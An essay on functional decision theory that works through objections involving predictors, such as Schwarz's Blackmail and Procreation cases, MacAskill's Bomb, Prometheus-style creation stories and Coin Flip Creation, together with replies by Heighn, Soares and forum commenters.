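Two other well-known objections to FDT also involve someone who acts on a prediction. In Schwarz's Blackmail, you have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it became public, and you can escape by paying a blackmailer $1. FDT tells you to refuse, which Schwarz thinks would be insane once the threat has arrived. The blackmailer's predictions are extremely reliable but not infallible, so you could be blackmailed even if you follow FDT. You are also certain that nothing similar will ever happen again, so refusing would not deter anyone.

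If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, an FDT agent keeps her dollar only if "extremely reliable" means that the chance of a mistaken threat is below one in a million.

Another commenter on Schwarz's post quoted a popular reply from the forum LessWrong. Its author argues that the story doesn't specify whether the person receiving the threat is the real you or a hypothetical version whose reaction the blackmailer is considering. On this view, your decision settles which one you are, because if you would refuse, you are probably hypothetical. Schwarz answered that he is certain he is real and nothing he can do would make him hypothetical. He could see what the author probably meant, but found no argument that it matters to rational choice.

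The stakes are much higher in MacAskill's Bomb case. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you to predict your choice. She put the bomb in Left if she predicted that you would take Right, and left it empty if she predicted that you would take Left. She errs only once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note saying that she predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction.

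FDT tells you to take Left and burn. If your procedure outputs "Right", there will almost certainly be a bomb and you will pay $100, whereas if it outputs "Left", there will almost certainly be no bomb and you will pay nothing. Heighn calculates that Left has the better expected result unless your life is worth more than $100 trillion trillion.

FDT's verdict depends on what the simulated chooser saw. As commenters on MacAskill's post pointed out, the predictor might have simulated someone who saw no bomb and would therefore take Left. Seeing a bomb would then mean that the predictor had made a mistake, and your response to it would not have influenced her prediction. In that case, FDT would also recommend paying the $100. MacAskill's objection requires a predictor who simulated your reaction to the bomb and the note, just as the driver has to predict what the traveller will do after arriving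 in the city.

MacAskill argues that FDT's advice violates a basic principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent who is certain of her situation and of what each act would bring her should choose the act that brings her the most utility. Paying the driver also violates this principle, at least for a selfish traveller, because she knows that she is in the city and that paying will cost her $1,000. Anyone who thinks that a selfish traveller should still pay has to give up Guaranteed Payoffs. Heighn therefore treats "But there is a bomb in Left!" as no better an objection than "But you're in town already!" and considers burning in Bomb just as rational as paying in Parfit's hitchhiker.

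The cases differ, however, in when an FDT agent has to accept a loss. The table uses a driver and a father who are 99% reliable. It also uses Yudkowsky and Soares's blackmailer, who demands $1,000 and wrongly expects payment with probability 0.0009.

| Case | What following FDT costs when the choice arises | How often an FDT agent bears this cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker | $1,000 | 99% of the time |
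| Procreation\* | $900,000 | 99% of the time |
| Blackmail | $1,000,000 instead of $1,000 | 0.09% of the time |
| Bomb | Burning to death instead of paying $100 | Once in a trillion trillion times |

In Blackmail and Bomb, an FDT agent suffers only when someone makes a rare mistake about her. Usually she receives no threat, or finds no bomb. Abram Demski uses this to defend FDT. He compares the person facing the bomb to a gambler who took a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour, lost, and complains that the bet was irrational. He thinks a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it, and that an agent's policy should be judged by the probabilities in that account. As Bomb is described, an agent who would take Left has almost no chance of seeing the bomb.

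This defence, that hardly anyone will ever have to follow advice that sounds absurd, does not carry over to the hitchhiker or Procreation\*. The driver predicts the traveller correctly and everything goes as well as it could under FDT, yet she still has to pay. Likewise, a daughter who follows FDT is miserable in the outcome she aims for by following it.

They can instead argue that the traveller gets something for her money. She is alive, while most people who would have refused to pay are dead. Someone who takes the bomb gets nothing in return, because only agents whose box was empty save the $100. One could therefore hold that people should pay for benefits they have received but need not suffer for benefits they have missed. On that view, the traveller should pay the driver, the victim should pay the blackmailer, and the last person in the universe should spend $100 and live.

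FDT doesn't make this distinction, and it wouldn't help the daughter if it did, because she too has already received the benefit: she exists and values existing. Someone who pays the driver because a benefit received calls for payment therefore has some reason to think that the daughter should have children, at least in Procreation\*. Someone who pays because she promised to, or because she is grateful to the person who saved her, can accept that the daughter stays childless and happy.

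## Beings created because of a predicted choice

Some stories from internet forums combine the hitchhiker and procreation cases. A creator predicts how a possible person would choose, and brings her into existence only if he likes the predicted choice. Unlike the father in the procreation case, who never tried to predict what his daughter would do, the creator responds to the person's own choice, so Heighn's complaint about fairness does not apply. The traveller was alive before the driver judged her, but this person did not exist when the creator made his prediction, so she had no earlier self who could have made a promise or hoped for a deal.

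### Prometheus and the two boxes

In *You're in Newcomb's Box* (2011), the blogger HonoreDB imagines that Omega, a trustworthy and powerful being common in these stories, shows you two boxes with $100 in each. You may take both or only box B, and your choice has no other consequences. Omega then reveals that a god called Prometheus created you. Prometheus examined many blueprints for human embryos, created those he guessed would grow into people who take only box B in this situation, and filed the rest away. His foresight was very good but not perfect.

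CDT and EDT agents take both boxes, since they know that they exist and $200 is more than $100. For the FDT agent, suppose that her life is worth $1,000,000 to her apart from the money, that never existing is worth nothing, and that Prometheus is right 99% of the time. If her procedure outputs "one box", the expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,100 = $990,099. If it outputs "both boxes", the expected value is 0.01 × $1,000,200 = $10,002. She therefore takes one box and gives up the extra $100, which corresponds to the hitchhiker's fare. With these values, she would do the same as long as Prometheus was right slightly more than half the time.

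Many readers thought this was a mistake. One pointed out that embryos can't think, so by the time anybody can consider the problem, she has already passed the test. Another pointed out that among people who actually exist, those who take both boxes have $200 and those who take one have $100. Both comments are correct, but the same is true of travellers who have reached the city.

A third commenter tried to explain why the cases differ. While she is still in the desert, the traveller can turn herself into someone who pays. If a person simply appeared in the city and Omega told her that a driver had rescued her, she would have made no such decision and could keep her money. This explanation suits anyone who thinks that travellers should pay because they have bound themselves, but not Yudkowsky and Soares, who think that an agent shouldn't need to bind herself.

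### Evolution in place of Prometheus

HonoreDB uses Prometheus to prepare for a more disturbing case. People say that they have eyebrows to keep rain and sweat out of their eyes. Taken literally, this explains the existence of eyebrows by what they do later, so it must be shorthand for a story about the eyebrows of earlier generations. HonoreDB argues that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem should read such explanations more literally. They already accept that box B is full because they are going to leave box A, so they should also accept that they exist because they are going to have lots of children.

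HonoreDB then replaces Prometheus with natural selection, calling it Azathoth after a mindless god in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. Natural selection tends to produce people whose designs lead them to reproduce. HonoreDB concludes that any theory that recommends taking one box, or paying the driver, also recommends trying to have as many descendants as possible, even by cheating, rape or murder. An agent could still weigh a lower chance of having existed against other things she values, but she would have to make sacrifices. HonoreDB did not want anyone to live this way and asked readers to refute the essay.

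If the argument worked, everyone would be in roughly the position of Schwarz's daughter, and their fathers would not need to have followed FDT.

The most common reply was that evolution doesn't model anyone. Prometheus considers what a particular person would do, whereas natural selection contains no computation resembling anyone's decision. HonoreDB answered with another predictor, who picks the past player who most reminds him of you and fills box B if and only if that player took one box. HonoreDB would still take one box if the difference in payouts were large enough to make up for the looser connection. This answer is fair up to a point, because FDT doesn't require a model, and the twins in the prisoner's dilemma don't model each other either. The original reply therefore doesn't work against Procreation, where the father ran the procedure himself.

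Other readers asked what their ancestors had been thinking. Those ancestors had never met HonoreDB's argument, and most presumably had children for ordinary reasons. One reader compared the proposal to making a deal with your past self, who had not yet heard of such deals. The same reader described a planet where the argument would work. Conditions there stay almost the same for an immense number of generations, and only durable spores survive from one generation to the next, so each generation faces the same problem anew. Another reader suggested that the argument might also bind our distant descendants if enough generations had first come to believe it by mistake, much as an accidental birth can start a family line that later members continue on purpose.

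In *notes on can you control the past*, Soares also imagines Omicron, Omega's little sister, who cannot work out what you will draw but can easily work out whether you will take one box. Someone may well have run your decision algorithm on a simple, abstract problem in the past, even though nobody has run a copy of you with all your memories. A father and daughter could run the same algorithm on the same problem if both reduced their choice to the few considerations in Schwarz's story. Real decisions about children can rarely be reduced that far, because they involve a particular partner, job and time of life. The reply about ancestors therefore weakens Procreation as a description of real families, but not as a thought experiment, since Schwarz stipulates that the daughter has reason to believe the choices were the same.

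### Genes and the smoking lesion

One commenter argued that HonoreDB had confused Newcomb's problem with the smoking lesion, where abstaining does not prevent the cancer. In the evolution case, defying one's drives to act well corresponds to smoking, and having as many children as possible corresponds to abstaining. Genes that incline people to defy their drives correspond to the lesion, because they also made their carriers less likely to be born. The evolution case is therefore not a problem for a theory that takes one box in Newcomb's problem but smokes in the lesion problem, as FDT does.

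Suppose, for example, that half of all possible people carry genes that incline them to have large families. If they existed, 80% of carriers would have a large family, compared with 20% of non-carriers. Because their ancestors had the same inclination, carriers had a 60% chance of being born, while non-carriers had a 40% chance.

Having a large family is then evidence of genes that were more likely to produce a living person. Someone who ignored the fact that she exists would put her chance of existing at (0.8 × 0.6) + (0.2 × 0.4) = 0.56 if she has a large family, and at (0.2 × 0.6) + (0.8 × 0.4) = 0.44 if she has a small one. But an EDT agent takes her existence into account, so for her the chance is 1 either way. An FDT agent does count the outcomes in which she doesn't exist, but her genes don't depend on the output of her decision procedure, so for her the chance is 0.5 either way. Only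 a hybrid theory that treated acts as evidence and ignored the fact that the agent exists would recommend the large family.

Defenders of HonoreDB's argument replied that a gene might affect someone's whole way of deciding, not just give her an urge. If a gene makes people decide against having children, then any ancestors who carried it would have decided the same way, and their descendants wouldn't exist. An opponent answered that he existed, so his ancestors had reproduced whatever genes they carried. An FDT agent can't use that answer, because the answer holds the past fixed.

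She can say instead that sharing a gene is not the same as sharing a procedure. Parent and child would share a procedure only if the gene determined how people respond to every relevant argument about having children. In that case they would be like the twins, and their situation would be a version of Procreation. The lesion reply is therefore a problem for Procreation only if the daughter's only reason to think she and her father choose alike is that they are related.

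The last and simplest reply is that people who defy evolution already exist, and nothing they do now can make their ancestors childless. An opponent of FDT can say the same about the Prometheus and father cases. This reply doesn't weaken Procreation as an objection to FDT, because Schwarz appeals to the same judgement. A defender of FDT who used it against HonoreDB would also have to take both boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem.

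### Parental care as a filter

A few months before HonoreDB's essay, SilasBarta drew a gentler lesson from evolution in *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* (2010). In SilasBarta's version of the hitchhiker case, Omega predicts perfectly and rescues only people who will afterwards pay one cent, so everyone who wakes up in a hospital bed will pay for a benefit they have already received. SilasBarta calls such a situation a Parfitian filter and suggests that natural selection is another. Parents make great sacrifices to look after their children because lines of parents who didn't care enough died out.

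SilasBarta then compares two explanations of parents' behaviour. One is that parents value their children's welfare as well as their own. The other is that they value only their own welfare but can use only decision theories that survive natural selection. Both predict the same acts, and SilasBarta prefers the second because it makes fewer assumptions about what people value. SilasBarta aims to show that acts people regard as moral can match those of a selfish agent with a good decision theory, and that the feeling that something is "just wrong" may be how people recognise a benefit that the act does not cause.

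If this is right, the sacrifice FDT recommends in Procreation is an extreme version of one most parents make. They give up sleep, money and freedom for their children, and most of them are alive because their own parents did the same.

But a filter explains which agents exist without giving them a reason to act. A commenter named Perplexed proposed that evolution left people with ordinary decision theory and adjusted their desires, so that they love their children and dislike breaking promises. Schwarz's caring CDT agent works the same way. This explanation also fits cases where the link to the past is missing. A woman whose parents abandoned her at birth, and who survived because strangers took her in, doesn't usually conclude that she has less reason to feed her own baby, though she presumably should if parents were selfish agents repaying a debt of this kind.

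SilasBarta's second explanation could still hold if the filter had produced a fixed habit of caring instead of a calculation. But such a habit is hard to distinguish from simply caring about one's children, and it does not support calculating as an FDT agent does.

### Raising the price of having been created

Leaving $100 behind is a small sacrifice for a life. ArisKatsaris replied to HonoreDB with a version in which the sacrifice is much larger. Prometheus creates only people he expects to choose horrible self-mutilation over a million dollars, and he is right 99.99% of the time. ArisKatsaris would take the money. If the two kinds of blueprint were equally common, about 10,000 of the people created would mutilate themselves for each one who took the million. But ArisKatsaris already knows their own type, and cares about their own outcome rather than the average for everyone Prometheus made.

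omnizoid used a similar case in the 2023 debate, in which an agent has a very high probability of creating people who will cut off their legs for no benefit. Heighn found this description unclear and filled in the details. The creator predicts almost perfectly whether people will cut off their legs, and makes only those who will. Everyone prefers life with legs to life without them, and life without them to not existing. On these assumptions, Heighn accepts that FDT agents would cut off their legs. Their procedure also runs in the creator's head while he is deciding whether to make them, and if it outputs "keep the legs" there, he doesn't.

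The added details matter because omnizoid's own wording would also fit a creator who predicts nothing and just gives people a compulsion to cut off their legs. FDT would then recommend that the agent keep her legs if she could, since the decision to create her didn't depend on what she would choose.

The higher the price, the more reliable the creator must be for FDT to recommend paying. As in the cases of the daughter and the traveller, FDT recommends paying only if the life of someone who pays is worth more than (1 − p)/p times the life of someone who refuses, where p is the creator's reliability.

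| Creator's reliability | Share of the better life's value that the worse life must keep |
|---|---|
| 90% | More than 11% |
| 99% | More than 1% |
| 99.99% | More than 0.01% |
| Perfect | Any amount above zero |

Suppose an ordinary life in ArisKatsaris's case is again worth $1,000,000, so life with the prize is worth $2,000,000. An FDT agent mutilates herself if her life afterwards would be worth more than about $200.

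This is not much of a defence against someone who finds the verdict absurd. A defender can respond to any particular sacrifice by saying that the creator isn't reliable enough, but the objector can then make him more reliable. The only firm limit is that the life must remain better than never existing. A larger sacrifice adds confidence that something has gone wrong, but it adds nothing to the logic of the objection. An agent who pays Prometheus $100 and one who cuts off her leg are following the same rule, so a person who accepts the first verdict and rejects the second needs a reason other than the size of the loss.

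A commenter on HonoreDB's essay suggested that people should refuse such demands collectively, to deter cruel parents from making them. Under FDT, a created person should refuse if her creator would have made her even without asking for her legs, like the driver who would settle for a lower fare. If he would otherwise have made nobody, or somebody else, she gains nothing by refusing.

The same commenters discussed a more ordinary case, in which your mother supports the Boston Celtics and had you only because she was 99.9% certain that you would support them too. It seems ridiculous to say that you must therefore support the team, even if you hate both it and her. HonoreDB said that cases about parents' expectations would have made a better second step than evolution. FDT's verdict depends on why she was so certain. She would be like Prometheus only if she had somehow worked through your decision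 in advance. If she had just noticed that fans' children nearly always become fans, her certainty did not come from your reasoning, and you can support whomever you like.

### Bob the Jerk

A forum problem from 2012 replaces the god with another possible person. Omega leaves you a machine that can create Bob, a jerk who would make your life worse. But in possible worlds where Bob exists and you don't, he has a similar choice about you, and he creates you if and only if you would create him.

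One commenter calculated when creating Bob would be worthwhile. Let Y be the value of a day of your life without Bob, and X the amount by which he reduces it. Suppose half the worlds start with only you and half with only Bob. If you would refuse to create him, you get Y in half the worlds and nothing in the rest, for an average of Y/2. If you would create him, you exist in all of them and get Y − X. An agent who evaluates policies updatelessly should therefore create Bob if X is less than Y/2.

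The assumption of equal numbers is doubtful. Another commenter pointed out that Bob is less likely to exist than you are, because his description includes yours: he is someone who would create you. If n worlds start with you for every one that starts with Bob, refusing to create him is worth nY/(n + 1) on average, so you should create him only if X is less than Y/(n + 1). If n is 1,000, that limit is about 0.1% of your happiness. The same commenter imagined an Anti-Bob, who creates you if you don't create Bob, and argued that anyone who takes Bob seriously should take Anti-Bob seriously too, although Anti-Bob is even less likely to exist.

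A third commenter removed these complications with another case about Prometheus, who flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates you unconditionally. If it lands tails, he creates you only if he predicts that you would pay him $100 after heads. The coin has landed heads and he asks for the money. If a life is worth $1,000,000 and he predicts perfectly, a policy of paying has an expected value of (0.5 × $999,900) + (0.5 × $1,000,000) = $999,950 and a policy of refusing has one of $500,000, so an updateless agent pays.

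This demand is stranger than Prometheus's first one. In the first case, the agent could say she existed because she was someone who takes one box. In this case, she would exist whatever her policy was, and she pays for the sake of a world that did not come about. Someone who thinks people should pay only for benefits they have received can leave the $100 for the first Prometheus and still refuse the second.

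### A coin that settles the choice

In all these stories, the creator's decision depends on the agent's. Johannes Treutlein's *Did EDT get it right all along?* (2017) describes the Coin Flip Creation problem, in which both decisions depend on a coin flip. You face Newcomb's problem, but Omega tells you that it flipped a coin before creating you. If the coin landed heads, Omega put $1,000,000 in the opaque box and made you so that you would take only that box in this problem. If it landed tails, Omega left the opaque box empty and made you so that you would take both boxes. You don't know how Omega did this. It may have given you a particular decision theory, or just added one rule to an ordinary human brain.

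An EDT agent treats taking one box as proof that the coin landed heads, so she values it at $1,000,000 and taking both at $1,000. A CDT agent gives heads a probability of one half whichever option she considers, so she expects $500,000 from one box and $501,000 from both. An FDT agent apparently gets the same figures as the CDT agent, because a coin doesn't run anyone's decision procedure.

In Treutlein's second version, Omega flips the coin and creates you as before, but then simulates your decision and fills the box accordingly.

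| | Coin fills the box | Simulation fills the box |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | One box |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| FDT | Both boxes | One box |

In both versions, everyone who takes one box finds the million, and everyone who takes both finds the opaque box empty. Treutlein found it odd that the best choice should change when the relation between choices and payoffs stays the same, and argued that taking one box, as EDT recommends, is right in both.

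A commenter replied with a story about three gurus, who teach CDT, EDT and a theory like FDT to orphans in their care. Each guru gets one child from heads and one from tails. Whatever the children have learned, the heads child takes one box and gets $1,000,000, and the tails child takes both and gets $1,000. Each guru's pupils average $500,500, so EDT deserves no credit for the rich ones. Treutlein answered that Omega could have arranged for the children to be persuaded by whichever theory led to the right act, so that they would feel no conflict between what they wanted to do and what they did.

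Heighn argued in 2022 that this isn't a decision problem. If the coin landed heads, Omega made the agent take one box, so she no longer follows FDT. If it landed tails, she takes both and gets $1,000, which is the most she can get when the other box is empty. In Newcomb's problem an agent can sensibly ask which procedure she would like to be running, but here the coin flip has already determined which one she runs. Heighn made the same objection to the second version.

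Treutlein had anticipated part of this. He wrote that physics determines everyone's choices and people still have to deliberate. He is right that determinism alone doesn't make a choice unreal. But an ordinary determined agent would act differently if her reasoning reached a different conclusion. If Omega has added a rule that overrides her reasoning, she would act the same way whatever she concluded, so advice is useless to her.

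### When a shared origin is not enough

Heighn's reply works if Omega overrides the agent's reasoning, but Treutlein's description also allows Omega to leave it intact. Suppose Omega has a stock of decision procedures and works out what each would do in this problem. After heads it installs a procedure that takes one box, and after tails it installs one that takes both. If an FDT agent's procedure outputs "both boxes", Omega installs it only after tails, and she finds an empty box. If it outputs "one box", Omega installs it only after heads, and she finds the million. Her procedure's output doesn't affect how the coin lands, but it does affect which result she can exist after, so FDT recommends one box. A commenter reached the same verdict for a selfish updateless agent, arguing that one can prove from the set-up that taking one box means finding the money.

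A common cause of two events produces only a correlation if it bypasses the agent's procedure or only supplies the desires that go into it. There is subjunctive dependence if one of the events happened because of what the procedure outputs, or because someone else ran the procedure.

MacAskill had argued that any such boundary leads to implausible jumps in what FDT recommends. He imagines a physical process, S, that tends to make people take one box and also causes money to appear in that box. FDT recommends taking both boxes, just as it recommends smoking in the smoking lesion problem. He then adds someone who looks at S and puts the money in the box if S indicates that the person choosing will take only that box. MacAskill presumed that FDT would now recommend taking one box because someone is making a prediction, though hardly anything has changed. Heighn replied that FDT would still recommend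 taking both, because its recommendation turns on subjunctive dependence, and reading S doesn't involve running the agent's decision procedure, just as the lesion doesn't. omnizoid disagreed, arguing that the forecast depends on whether the person will take one box because of S.

Heighn is right about what FDT implies if S is a crude tendency, but there are intermediate cases. In Oesterheld's Two-Boxing Gene problem, Omega decides whether to fill the box by checking for a gene that correlates with people's choices. Treutlein reports Wei Dai's argument that if Omega found this gene by studying which genes go with which decision algorithms, the algorithms' outputs helped determine the study's results. The gene would then serve as an indirect simulation. If followers of an updateless theory all took one box, any gene peculiar to them would indicate taking one box.

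Prometheus is also an in-between case. He had only a blueprint of an embryo, which can't have included the arguments the resulting person would hear twenty years later. If he rejected blueprints with a gene common among greedy people, the gene is like the lesion in the Smoking Lesion problem, and an FDT agent can take her $200. If he foresaw her upbringing and worked through her reasoning to its conclusion, she should leave $100 behind. HonoreDB says only that his predictions were very good, which is compatible with either method.

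The same question arises about the father in Schwarz's case. A father who only passed on a cautious temperament, or a liking for large families, plays the same role as the lesion, no matter how often such fathers and daughters choose alike. Schwarz avoids this problem by supposing that the father "followed FDT" when he faced the same choice, so he ran the procedure himself. A daughter who knows only that she takes after her father has no reason under FDT to make herself miserable by having children.

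## Why an agent that already exists might weigh its chance of existing

Suppose the father did use the same decision procedure as his daughter. She still knows that he had her, and nothing she decides now can change that. Yet if she follows FDT, she takes into account the outcomes in which he had no child, and those outcomes determine her choice. The traveller who has reached the city and the people Prometheus created reason the same way if they follow FDT. Anyone who defends FDT's verdict in any of these cases has to explain why an agent should give weight to a danger she has already escaped.

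### Two calculations

Write E for the fact that the daughter exists. If she takes E as given, the value of an act is

V(act, given E) = sum over outcomes o of P(o, if she does the act, given E) × U(o)

On Heighn's figures, this is $100,000 for having children and $1,000,000 for refraining. An updateless agent evaluates a policy instead, which here is a rule for what to do if she exists and faces the choice. She evaluates it before taking E into account:

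V(policy) = P(E, if policy) × V(act, given E) + P(not E, if policy) × U(never existing)

With a father who is 99% reliable and nonexistence worth zero, this gives the familiar $99,000 for having children and $10,000 for refraining. The two formulas assign the same value to each life and differ only in the chance of existing, which the formula for acts sets to 1 whatever she does. A commenter on *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's "On Functional Decision Theory"*, Heighn's first reply to Schwarz, wrote that a "trivial calculation" shows winning agents have children in this case. The arithmetic is trivial, but it doesn't give someone who knows E a reason to use the formula for policies.

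An agent that evaluates policies updatelessly still uses what it sees. A sensible umbrella policy, for example, assigns one act to wet mornings and another to dry ones. Since the policy doesn't affect the weather, the best policy picks whatever is best on each kind of morning, and evaluating with or without updating gives the same advice. The two methods can disagree only if the policy affects how likely an observation is, or if the result after one observation depends on what the agent would have done after another. A defender of FDT can therefore say that taking one's observations as given is a shortcut that works in ordinary life but fails when someone else's decision depends on one's policy.

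The policy of an agent facing transparent boxes specifies what to do if box B is full and what to do if it is empty. The daughter's policy is odder because it covers only the case in which she exists. If she doesn't exist, she can't observe that fact or act on it.

### The decision in the earlier copy

Heighn's most recent answer, from August 2025, is that the agent knows less than she seems to. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* introduces a case called Identical Rooms. Omega flips a fair coin and puts you to sleep in one of two identical white rooms. When you wake up, you may take a box that contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads or a $100 fine if it landed tails. The expected value of taking it is (0.5 × $10,000) − (0.5 × $100) = $4,950, so you should take it. Heighn thinks asking what you should do if the coin landed tails is pointless, because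 you can't tell how it landed.

According to Heighn, MacAskill makes this mistake about Bomb. The predictor simulated the chooser, and the simulated chooser saw the same bomb and note. The chooser is therefore both the simulation and the real person, at different times, and has to make one decision for both. Heighn treats counterfactual mugging similarly. In that problem, Omega flips a coin and, after tails, asks you for $100. After heads, he gives you $10,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid after tails. Someone who has just heard that the coin landed tails seems to have no reason to pay. But if Omega predicts by simulation, a simulated person hears the same request after heads. Anyone who hears it should therefore give tails a probability of only one half, and the problem has the same structure as Identical Rooms.

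This defence relies on a simulation, so one reader wondered whether FDT requires people to believe that they might be simulated. Another replied that it doesn't, and that cases in which you might be a simulation need a separate analysis.

The same commenter thought MacAskill's analysis of Bomb was wrong for another reason. If the predictor might leave no note, a note saying "Left" or a note saying "Right", a policy must specify which of the two boxes to take in each situation, so there are eight possible policies instead of two. One of them is to take the box the note doesn't name whenever there is a note. A predictor who always left truthful notes would always be wrong about someone with that policy, so the story can't guarantee both truthful notes and near-perfect predictions for every chooser. The commenter concluded that FDT would recommend taking Right on seeing the note under almost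 any reasonable assumptions about when notes appear. This objection doesn't apply to Procreation, because a daughter who would refrain rarely exists but doesn't make her father unreliable.

The earlier-copy defence fits Procreation badly because a simulation sees what the real chooser sees, whereas the daughter can easily tell that she isn't her father. Discussing Procreation\* with a commenter, Heighn replied that the procedure runs first in the father and then, if it outputs "have children", in the daughter too. Heighn therefore found the question "Should I procreate?" misleading, since the person asking it might not exist. Heighn added that if we assume she does exist, little remains to be decided, because her father had a child and she will do as he did. That would be true if he were perfectly reliable. But if he is only 99% reliable, she can exist and still choose not to have children,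 so the case needs a decision theory.

Even a daughter who couldn't tell whether she was the parent or the child would lack the reason that a simulated chooser has. In Newcomb's problem, a simulated chooser who takes one box causes the real chooser to find a million dollars, which gives her a reason to take one box if she cares about the real chooser. Schwarz's daughter cares about her own existence. If she were in her father's position, having a child would make her miserable and give a life to someone else.

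### Whether she might be merely supposed

In a popular LessWrong reply that a reader quoted to Schwarz, and that appears in full in the discussion *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*, the user dxu tries to do without a simulation. dxu imagines that Omega predicts the result of a chess game between you and Garry Kasparov, and gives you $500 if he predicts that you would win. The game never takes place, but whether you get the money depends on how it would go. One could also tell the story from the point of view of the player in the imagined game, who suddenly finds herself in a white void with Kasparov across the board and doesn't know she is hypothetical.

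dxu thinks that every thought experiment in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper allows this change of viewpoint. On dxu's view, a blackmail victim's decision determines whether she is actual or merely possible, and if she would refuse, her refusal is the reason the actual person never receives a threat.

This has some appeal in a blackmail case, because the possible victim has an actual counterpart who benefits. In Procreation, a daughter who would refrain is probably a merely possible person too, but she has no actual counterpart who is happy. On dxu's view, she chooses between being real but miserable and being happy in a situation that never occurs. Another commenter thought dxu had misdescribed the uncertainty. On this commenter's account, you know that you are the person being blackmailed but not whether you exist, and your decision determines whether you do.

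A third commenter replied that nobody can be unsure whether they exist, quoting "Cogito, ergo sum". You might wonder whether your mind runs on neurons or on a computer, but you exist either way. The commenter also pointed out that people can predict each other without creating anyone. For example, someone can conclude from a man's nervous look that he would give in to blackmail, without producing a second conscious man. If a blackmailer did create a conscious simulation of the man, CDT might recommend refusing too, because the simulated man's refusal could protect the real one.

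Schwarz, who was just as sure that he was real, thinks that how a situation came about generally doesn't affect which choice in it is right. dxu finds this assumption intuitively compelling but thinks it is false. Schwarz could find no argument against it.

dxu anticipated part of the objection, and compared describing a hypothetical person's view to writing fiction. A character in a novel can be certain that she exists, and she is wrong. But it doesn't follow that a reader who is certain of her own existence might be wrong too. A novelist can write that a character is thinking without anyone's doing the thinking. The daughter is actually thinking about whether to have children, so she can rule out being a character of that kind.

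### A choice that would contradict what she sees

Soares defends FDT without requiring anyone to doubt that they exist. He imagines someone who says that you may have a cookie or a bonk on the head, and that you will choose the bonk. If you chose the cookie, this description would be false, so you can't use it to work out what would happen then. He thinks the traveller's situation at the cash machine is similar. If the driver's prediction was accurate, nobody who reaches the city refuses to pay, because people who would refuse die in the desert. Soares therefore denies that an FDT traveller gives up a sure gain by paying, since she never had the option of keeping the money in the city.

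Drivers and fathers make mistakes, but Soares argues that one can divide any such problem into a part where the prediction is accurate and a part where it is not. A father who is 99% reliable is equivalent, for this purpose, to one who has a 98% chance of reasoning exactly as his daughter does and a 2% chance of tossing a fair coin. The calculation then becomes:

| | Output: have children | Output: refrain |
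|---|---|---|
| Father reasons as she does (98%) | She exists and is miserable: $100,000 | She does not exist: $0 |
| Father tosses a coin (2%) | Even chance of a miserable life: $50,000 | Even chance of a happy life: $500,000 |
| Expected value | $99,000 | $10,000 |

If the father tossed a coin, every theory recommends that the daughter refrain from having children. If he reasoned as she does, she cannot both refrain and exist, so the happy, childless life that a CDT daughter imagines is impossible. Soares claims that the theories agree about how to combine these two cases, and says he has sketched a proof. If he is right, anyone who rejects FDT's verdict would have to reject it even when father and daughter are assumed to make the same choice.

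The daughter can reply that she doesn't know which kind of father she had. If she refrains, she will have shown that he tossed a coin, in which case she should refrain. Soares accepts that a theory can consistently permit this reasoning, as EDT does when it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem if the box is opaque but both if they are transparent. But he thinks the agent is mistaken to treat the other party's accuracy as if it were under her control.

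That objection counts against anyone who claims that refraining *makes* her father a coin-tosser, but a causal decision theorist doesn't need to claim this. She can say that her father's method and decision are both already fixed, and that she can't influence either. She then has to admit that in the 98% case she is comparing her actual life with one that couldn't have happened. But FDT requires her to suppose something at least as strange, that her father never had a child even though she is sitting there.

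Soares also argues that agents who reason like the EDT agent would want to change. If they expected to be stranded in the desert one day, they would pay to become people who keep their word to drivers. Blackmailers could also exploit them. These are serious drawbacks for someone who can plan ahead, but no one can plan ahead for coming into existence.

### Binding and having the right disposition

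Long before FDT, philosophers discussed agents who change themselves in advance. Schwarz takes the term "binding" from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne (2004). Someone who binds herself to take one box turns her future self into an automaton that will carry out the plan without reconsidering it. According to Schwarz, the three philosophers show that this ability would help in several puzzles involving infinity, and conclude that an ideally rational agent needs it. More familiar examples come from game theory, where people often do badly because they can't make a believable threat or promise.

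Schwarz has some sympathy for this conclusion. Christopher Meacham (2010) compares it to the claim that ideally rational agents must be able to randomise their choices. Meacham thinks that claim is clearly false, but Schwarz has defended it. In either case, a bound agent who takes one box hasn't decided to take it, because her earlier self made the decision when it could still affect the prediction.

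Ordinary binding is useful only to someone who knows about a problem in advance. Wolfgang Spohn (2011) recommends that people bind themselves to take one box even if they have no idea whether they will ever face Newcomb's problem. Schwarz describes how this recommendation might lead to a theory like FDT. People might turn themselves into agents who blindly do whatever successful agents do. One might then say that they should do this deliberately, choosing an act because successful agents are disposed to choose it. Schwarz places FDT in the same family as Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory" and a theory that Meacham considers. In his referee's report, he also compared FDT with David Gauthier's proposal in *Morals by Agreement*. Cases like blackmail and the twin prisoner's dilemma motivated both Gauthier and Fisher, and Schwarz complained that Yudkowsky and Soares mentioned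 neither philosopher.

The last of these steps is the controversial one. omnizoid accepts that someone can benefit from being disposed to act irrationally later, but insists that the later act is still irrational. Defenders of FDT reply that it makes little sense to want a disposition and then criticise the acts that express it. This reply is fairly persuasive for the traveller, who wanted the disposition, but less so for the daughter.

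| Case | When the agent could first have wanted the disposition | What the disposition brings about |
|---|---|---|
| Parfit's hitchhiker | In the desert, before the driver judges her | Her rescue |
| Newcomb's problem, announced in advance | Before the prediction | A full box |
| Prometheus | Only after he has created her | Her creation, if he foresees it accurately |
| Schwarz's Procreation | Only after her father has had her | Nothing that benefits her |

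Even if the daughter followed Spohn's advice as soon as she was old enough to understand it, she would be years too late to influence her father. So someone who thinks the traveller should pay because she would have bound herself to pay can consistently think the daughter should remain childless.

This combination of views is also stable over time. Soares observes that an agent who could rewrite herself would become someone who pays drivers, provided the drivers make their predictions after the rewrite. If a CDT daughter rewrites herself in this way at eighteen, she pays for every ride from then on and is probably rescued whenever she needs to be. She still has no children, because her father made his choice before she rewrote herself.

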